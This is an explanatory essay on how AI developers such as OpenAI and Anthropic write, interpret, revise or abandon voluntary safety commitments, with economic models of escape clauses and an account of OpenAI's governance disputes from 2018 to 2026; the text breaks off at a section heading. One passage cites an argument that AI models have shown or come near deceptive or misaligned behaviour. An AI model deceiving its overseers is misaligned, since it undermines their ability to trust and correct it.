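# How AI developers weaken or keep their own safety commitments: internal disagreement, reserved exceptions and policy revision, 2018 to 2026

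## What a self-imposed safety commitment is, and how its author can leave it

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Most frameworks cover three risks: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems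 that automate AI research.

Most safety practices at AI developers are voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. So a developer typically writes its own promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026, withdrawing its commitment to pause.

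### The if-then form

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, gives the general form in his Carnegie Endowment essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay release or development until they are.

Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could coach an amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That ability is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The amateur in his example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He suggests that a "substantial" chance of success might mean more than 10 percent.

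The decisive test would be to give such people the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed. Nobody can run it, because it would involve making and releasing weapons, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably some way from the threshold, but one that does well might be close, and a careful developer acts before knowing for certain.

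The developer must then reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and make it very unlikely that a terrorist group obtains the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means stopping training as the warning signs appear. A promise to stop until the safeguards exist is called a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

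Testing burdens a developer less than a pause does, which helps explain why the format spread. The Carnegie Endowment essay recommends it as a compromise because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon get real safeguards soon, while people who expect them late or never get little more than some testing. This is a political strength, but some of those who agreed may never have expected to do more than test. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical promise from 2020 to halt development if AI systems showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come near it, so the pause would now be due. That reading of the evidence is open to dispute, and the companies wrote their actual thresholds later, when Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to his own.

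### Four ways out

If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, a developer that wants to go ahead can get out of its commitment in four ways. None of them requires the consent of anyone outside the company.

A developer can invoke an exit clause, wording in the commitment that lets its author suspend or lower it under stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment essay recommends that early voluntary promises include one allowing the developer to stop complying if somebody who does not follow the same rules is close to building a more capable model. An exit clause that depends on a rival is a competitor clause, and several developers wrote versions of it into their frameworks between 2023 and 2025. A developer that invokes one has literally kept its word, but it has to assert that such a rival exists.

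The revision power, the author's right to rewrite the whole policy, requires no such assertion. METR found an update provision in all twelve frameworks, so the right to revise was more common than any promise to halt. In the version of the RSP that METR examined, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews a change and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and Microsoft states that advances in the science may remove the need for existing requirements. Magic, a smaller developer, reserves the right to raise its threshold over time with its board's approval. Outsiders can at least compare the new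 text with the old one to see what changed.

A developer can also leave a commitment by reading it loosely, which gives outsiders much less to compare because the text doesn't change. The people who apply the framework decide that the model falls short of the threshold or that the safeguards suffice, and the wording often gives them room to do so. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Google DeepMind lists recommended security levels and then adds "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Meta's procedure combines interpretation with revision. When a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta pauses and looks for remaining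 barriers to catastrophe, and if it finds some, it updates the framework with new scenarios and classifies the model again. This could be honest risk analysis, but it could equally be a way to justify a lower classification, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Numerical thresholds leave somewhat less room for interpretation. Elon Musk's company xAI undertakes to deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark, although xAI also helped to build the benchmark.

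The last way out is breach, in which the developer leaves the promise in place but does not keep it. Breach is the most embarrassing of the four if anyone notices. If nobody does, the developer faces no consequences, so some companies' announced intentions to commission outside audits matter more than they may seem to. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and judged AI laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, though this is one analyst's rating. He included them because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

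### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists have a well-known argument that a company can make a promise sincerely and later drop it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that would prefer to have no houses on a flood plain. If people were sure the government would never build dams or levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, so they build there and the government then adds the flood protection. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient choice is to let everyone copy it, but if people expect the government to allow that, they will invent less.

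The mathematics is short. In a two-period version the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well everything turns out. The public's early decision x₁ depends on the policy it expects later. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as history. An official who could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on x₁, and this adds a term to the condition for the best policy:

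$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The two officials make the same choice only if this term is zero, which happens when the later policy had no effect on early decisions or when those decisions made no difference to the outcome. Otherwise the plan that was best at the start stops being best later, although nobody's goals have changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their official weighs the entire future correctly at every step. The problem arises because nothing makes the later official care about expectations that have already influenced people's decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that this happens even in a society of identical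 households, with no greedy despot and no clash of interests.

Applying this to AI developers takes a little inference. A researcher joins a company because it has promised to pause, a legislator leaves the subject to industry for another session, or a rival publishes a similar promise. These are the x₁ decisions, and the developer benefits from them early. By the time the threshold is reached, the researcher has moved house and the bill has failed, so the pause appears to have only drawbacks for the developer. The fit is imperfect, because a company will also want people to believe its next promise. A developer may also leave a commitment because it has learned that the threshold was badly drawn, which is a good reason and has nothing to do with time inconsistency. The two cases can look identical from outside, since a company would explain either one by saying that circumstances had changed.

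The classic remedy is to rule out the later choice or attach a penalty to it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain strength by giving up options. For example, an army can burn the bridge behind it so that its enemy believes it will not retreat. A developer could give up options by signing a contract that others can enforce, handing the decision to trustees it cannot remove, or asking for a law that would bind it. If it can rewrite its promise next month, only concern for its reputation holds it to that promise.

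### The case for an exception

Why not burn the bridge, then? Because sometimes the army does need to retreat.

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyzes this problem for central banks. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will respond badly to large economic shocks. Lohmann's solution is for the government to keep the power to dismiss the banker, with a penalty for using it. In ordinary times the penalty protects the banker. In an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. The size of the penalty determines how severe a shock must be before the commitment yields.

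Policymakers are also reluctant to write a rule that has no exit. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observed that the cost of going back on one's word is a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. An AI company might similarly publish no framework, or set its thresholds so high that no model will reach them. A commitment with an openly stated exception may restrain the company more than either of these.

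Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain what makes an exception honest. An escape clause, as they define it, lets a country suspend concessions it has made without violating the agreement. Nearly all trade agreements contain one, because no government can foresee how hard its own industries will press for protection. In their model, two countries first bargain over the agreement, including the penalty for using the clause, and then set their trade barriers in each period as random political shocks hit each of them. A country under severe pressure can raise its barriers, pay the penalty, and return to cooperation in the next period with its reputation intact. The other country tolerates this because it may want the same relief one day.

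How well an escape clause works depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause all the time and the agreement enforces little, but if it is too high, a country in serious trouble abandons the agreement altogether. Under the older world trade rules, a government that used the clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments could also file antidumping complaints, which gave similar protection with a lighter penalty, and trade scholars nicknamed these a poor man's escape clause. A heavy penalty on one exit therefore does not restrain a party that can use another with a lighter penalty.

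Private information makes the problem harder. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, examined the case in which only the government knows how much pressure it faces. An AI developer is in the same position. It knows what its model can do and how badly it wants the revenue, and it may be the only party that has assessed the rival. A penalty for using the exit helps because it gives a developer that could manage the pause a reason not to claim an emergency.

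The trade analogy makes safety frameworks look more binding than they are. A trading country has partners who watch for violations and can retaliate, and it can use an escape clause only temporarily. A developer that writes its own competitor clause doesn't negotiate the consequences of using it with anyone, and it never has to resume its original commitment unless it has said it will.

### The price of leaving: an invented example

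This example uses made-up numbers in arbitrary units. A developer has a model over its threshold and no adequate safeguards. It would lose 10 in revenue and position by pausing, and 4 in reputation by openly breaking its promise. It would lose 1 by invoking the competitor clause in its framework, since it can point to the text.

On these figures alone the developer breaks the promise, because 4 is less than 10. It keeps the promise only if it places enough value on averting the harm that a release would cause. Call that value A, so the net loss from pausing is 10 − A. Without the clause, the developer pauses when 10 − A is less than 4, so A must be above 6. With the clause, the net loss must be below 1, so A must be above 9. If A is between 6 and 9, the developer releases only because the clause exists.

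The strength of this case against competitor clauses depends on A, which varies with what the rival does. If nobody else is near this capability, a pause delays its arrival, and A might be 8. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, a pause doesn't prevent the harm, and A might be 0. If the rival is close but pausing still does some good, perhaps because two such models are worse than one or because the rival might pause too, say A is 7.

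| Situation | Net cost of pausing | No clause; breach costs 4 | Clause costs 1; usable only if a rival really is close | Clause costs 1; developer judges freely | Clause costs 3.5; developer judges freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival close (A = 8) | 2 | Pauses | Pauses | Invokes clause | Pauses |
| Rival close, pause still helps (A = 7) | 3 | Pauses | Invokes clause | Invokes clause | Pauses |
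| Rival close, pause achieves nothing (A = 0) | 10 | Breaks promise | Invokes clause | Invokes clause | Invokes clause |

The clause clearly makes sense in the bottom row. Without it, the developer loses 10 by pausing, which protects no one, or 4 by breaking its word. With it, the developer loses 1 and keeps some credibility for its next promise. The top row shows the danger of letting the developer judge for itself whether a rival is close. It can use the clause while losing only 1, so it will conclude that a rival is close even when none is. Having an outsider judge the facts would fix this, but it would not fix the problem in the middle row, where a rival really is close and the pause would still have helped.

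With a higher penalty of 3.5 for using the escape clause, the developer pauses in both cases where pausing does some good and leaves only when it does none, and nobody has to verify anything. This is the balance that Rosendorff and Milner describe. Any penalty above 3 and below 4 works. Above 4, the developer loses less by breaching the commitment, so it doesn't use the clause. The smallest penalty among the four exits limits how strong the commitment is, so the clause no longer matters if the developer can rewrite its policy at a loss of 1.5, or read it loosely at a smaller loss.

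### When the developer is several people

The example has so far treated the developer as a single mind, and companies are not like that. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what members do when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and object, which he called voice. (His "exit" is a person's departure and has nothing to do with exit clauses.)

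Suppose the invented developer has five leaders who decide by majority. The competitor clause is left out for now, so leaving the promise costs 4. The leaders disagree about A, the harm the pause would avert, and estimate it at 10, 8, 7, 4 and 2. Their net costs of pausing are therefore 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8. Three of these are below the cost of leaving the promise, so the company pauses by three votes to two.

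Argument alone can end the restraint. If a colleague persuades the third leader, perhaps correctly, that the pause would avert 5 rather than 7, that leader's net loss from pausing rises to 5 and the leaders vote three to two for release. The exit clause can also end the restraint, without anyone changing their view of the danger. If the clause is restored and using it means a loss of 1, four of the five leaders prefer to leave.

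If the original vote is held without the clause and the leader who cares most resigns, two votes remain on each side. If the chief executive wants release and either has the casting vote or fills the empty seat with someone who agrees, the restraint ends. One resignation has then reversed the decision, although no leader's estimates or valuations have changed. Hirschman worried about this pattern, in which the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have objected most effectively.

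Protest raises the penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose staff object loudly enough that the penalty would be 7, in resignations, bad press and failed recruitment. Among the four remaining leaders, those whose net losses from pausing are 2, 3 and 6 now prefer to pause, and the restraint survives three to one, even without the colleague who left. A resignation can also raise the penalty if the person explains publicly why they left. A quiet one, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, removes a vote and adds nothing to the penalty. The threat to resign is stronger than either because the person keeps their vote. With all five leaders present and a penalty of 7, the company pauses by four to one. Hirschman argued more generally that voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave. He also described what happens to those who never would, using the example of officials who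 opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters, let them speak, and discounted what they said.

Protest also has to raise the penalty for the exit the company means to use. While the penalty for invoking the clause is 1, anger only at an open breach changes no votes. Staff would have to treat invoking the clause as a betrayal in its own right, and raise that penalty above 3, before the four remaining leaders were even tied.

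The dissenters are not necessarily right. Some will want a looser promise, and they may have the better argument if a rival really is about to release the same model. In that case, a protest that raises the penalty for leaving the commitment above 10 forces the company into a pause that prevents no harm.

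## 2018 to 2024: disputes inside OpenAI over who decides on safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation, with Elon Musk among its founders. In 2018, five years before METR introduced the safety framework, it published a Charter containing its first promise to hold back. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that a race late in development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

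The Charter clause is the opposite of a competitor clause, because it makes a rival's progress a reason for OpenAI to stop. But OpenAI alone decides whether the rival has good enough values, is careful enough and is really ahead, and how likely it is to succeed. A leader who distrusts the rival never has to estimate its chances. The two-year figure is only an illustration, and AGI is a loose term. OpenAI and Microsoft may have defined it in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Two directors could read the clause in good faith and disagree about whether it applied. OpenAI also gave itself a reason to keep racing when it wrote in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

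### A nonprofit board and a cap on profits

The founders were already fighting over who would make such judgements. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed taking charge of OpenAI, either by holding most of the shares in a new for-profit arm or by making it part of Tesla. His fellow founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) quote Altman's later testimony that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

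In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff. Investors and employees could profit only up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result.

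This was a serious attempt to give up options in Schelling's sense, because the directors who would decide whether to stop had no financial stake in carrying on. However, they could not run the company without employees and investors, who did have a stake. OpenAI also wrote that it might update the arrangement as the world changed, and in 2025 it replaced the capped-profit company.

One director, Holden Karnofsky, objected to the conversion at the time. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 (quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*) that he thought the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. After a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt someone to investigate the new structure, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several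 employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the minutes, but their accuracy is the point in dispute.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Staff had already won at least one argument by threatening to leave, which is the effect Hirschman described. In the account that thezvi quotes, OpenAI executives discussed a fundraising idea called the "countries plan" internally. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about it. One critic of the plan thought Altman had given more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

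The next dispute concerned the Charter clause. Microsoft pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei, a senior figure at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it, though Altman doesn't remember this.

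OpenAI could assist a rival without merging with it, so the veto did not strictly contradict the Charter. But three months earlier, when it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI had explained the clause as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if OpenAI's investors received nothing. If Amodei's account is right, OpenAI then gave an investor the power to block such a merger and left the Charter unchanged. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI still cited both the clause and the profit cap as parts of its structure that gave it good incentives.

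Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Safety was only part of the reason. According to Amodei's notes, Altman told the siblings in a meeting that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup, but the executive denied it when Daniela brought them in. Altman says he accused the siblings only of "political behavior". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever did not know Amodei's exact terms, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

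It is hard to tell whether people wanted more authority for its own sake or to make sure the company kept its promise, since nobody outside the company could enforce it. Either way, OpenAI lost the executive who had made the clause his first demand, and it gained a competitor that might one day qualify as the project the clause describes.

### Why the board removed Altman

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that removing Altman was not feasible until several directors had left for other reasons and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. On 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman.

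The board said publicly that it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, a phrase quoted in *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Toner gave much the same explanation at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, describing a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight rather than a single cause.

Much of the written case came from a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he gathered evidence for about a year. He sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology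 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) describes Murati's testimony, in which she complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

In the memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a company lawyer's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board. This internal board reviewed models before release. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert engaged by Musk's side, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was accurate.

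Sutskever's evidence doesn't establish those facts. He heard the story from Murati and never asked the lawyer concerned. Under questioning he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed this, though he had thought he knew at the time.

The evidence is better for an earlier incident in India. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and that Altman didn't mention it during many hours of briefing the board. McCauley found out because an employee pulled her aside as she was leaving the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, also remembered the missed review and said it was "kind of completely ignored". McCauley also testified, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, that Altman had not told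 the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. Altman's candour was also a safety matter because a board can't enforce a review requirement if it doesn't know that someone skipped the review.

The directors' conduct had weaknesses too. Sutskever didn't speak to the people his memo named as witnesses, and he knew of no other director who had. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. There was also a quarrel about Toner. In October she had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. McCauley accused Altman of lying to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

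### Five days in November

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". The executive team warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it, which gives her view some support. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

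More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Employees had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. It is unclear from the signatures how much this influenced them, and some signed because they cared about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be less committed to safety. Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he wanted to save the company and was not worried about his own equity.

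Investors also applied pressure. Fortune (2025) attributes Altman's return after five days to both employees and investors. According to a lawyer's summary of testimony in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of a new board. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it could offer every OpenAI employee a job, which gave it more influence than a vote would have. The 2019 rules had kept directors with financial stakes out of decisions where profit and mission might conflict, but they did not address employees' ability to leave together.

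The directors also held talks that weekend about merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the board received a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership as part of the merger. He was very unhappy about it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft's veto over mergers may have been one of them, but this is a guess, since Sutskever didn't know what the obstacles were.

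Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure in itself. At the trial, he testified that the outgoing board had formally fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

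### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This is compatible with Toner's testimony, which was about honesty and oversight. OpenAI released no full report, and outsiders can't tell from the summary what the investigators concluded about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

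Farrow and Marantz found current and former employees who were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Altman believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing doubts about the report's integrity might require another investigation. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, but felt too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

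In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Fortune (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find on 18 May 2026 that he had filed too late, and the judge agreed. According to International Business Times, the deadlines for his three claims had fallen between August 2021 and August 2022. The trial therefore did not settle whether the defendants had betrayed the mission. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk announced that he would appeal.

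The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding commitments. The case produced sworn testimony, though mostly from people with something at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company and was asking for Altman's removal. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

### Twenty per cent of the compute

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this research. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the pledge at more than $1 billion.

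Half a dozen people told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that the team never got close to that share. They said it received a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, and one researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

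These figures are hard to compare with the promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could mean 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team that received 2 per cent in its first year was on schedule. The promise was also for a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas the figure of 1 to 2 per cent is a share of the company's total compute. If that total had doubled since July 2023, 2 per cent of it would equal 4 per cent of the old total, which is close to 5 per cent a year.

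Other evidence counts against this generous reading. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. A plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year also requires a team that still exists by then, but OpenAI disbanded this one after ten months. OpenAI later gave a different explanation, telling US senators in 2024 that it had meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could say it had not broken the pledge, and the claim would be hard to disprove without the company's own accounts of its compute.

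Researchers had relied on the promise by then. According to the retelling in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said that the pledge was a key part of recruiting many people and that OpenAI broke it. Leike called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool". This resembles the problem Kydland and Prescott described. OpenAI benefited from the promise when people joined or stayed, and afterwards the compute was only an expense.

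Murati's role also makes it hard to divide OpenAI into a safety camp and a commercial camp. She supplied most of the evidence against Altman in Sutskever's memo, but she helped deny the safety team its chips.

### May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reports. He added that his team had struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He later testified that he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company better.

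Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI moved the safety researchers into its wider research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work beside the people building a model may have more influence on it than a separate team does. But they no longer have their own budget, which outsiders could have compared with what OpenAI had promised, and Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

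### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Leike criticised OpenAI openly, which many former employees could not safely do. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Those who refused would lose equity they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the equity of those who signed if they broke the agreement or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. This is direct evidence that money discouraged open criticism, though how much criticism it prevented is unknown.

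No one had publicly challenged the terms until the news site Vox revealed them in May 2024. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting its paperwork. The publicity led the company, within days, to tell former employees that it would not enforce the terms and to release most of them from their promise not to disparage it.

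In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The letter could not bind any company, but the signatories had identified a real obstacle. Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has reinterpreted a promise or quietly failed to keep it, and the exit agreements had attached a financial penalty to telling anyone else.

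### From dissent to weaker commitments

The best-documented link between the defeat of dissenters and a weaker commitment is Sutskever's absence. Kahn's sources describe him as the only person on the Superalignment team with enough political capital to win it compute. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and he had no access to the team's research. Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the crisis. One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. These accounts could both be true if a shortage that began in July worsened after November, but the sources are all anonymous and OpenAI did not comment.

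The new board may have been more permissive than the old one, since the directors who had tried to discipline Altman were gone, but the testimony includes no example of a release that the old board would have stopped and the new one allowed. OpenAI also made its written commitments more specific by publishing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the dissenters lost. But it had already set up the team responsible in October, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

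OpenAI later weakened the wording of its broader promises. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit its 2018 promise to step aside for another project, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. No public account connects either change to the departures of 2020 or 2024. The people who had argued hardest for the original wording had left by then, but we can only guess whether they would have prevented the changes.

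## 2023 to 2025: the exceptions written into safety frameworks, and how they widened

Dario Amodei had quarrelled with OpenAI over a veto that undercut its Charter. Anthropic, which he later co-founded, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and also reserved a narrow exception for itself. Over the next twenty months, Anthropic widened that exception, OpenAI wrote one of its own, and both companies relaxed other rules unrelated to rivals.

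### An exception for emergencies

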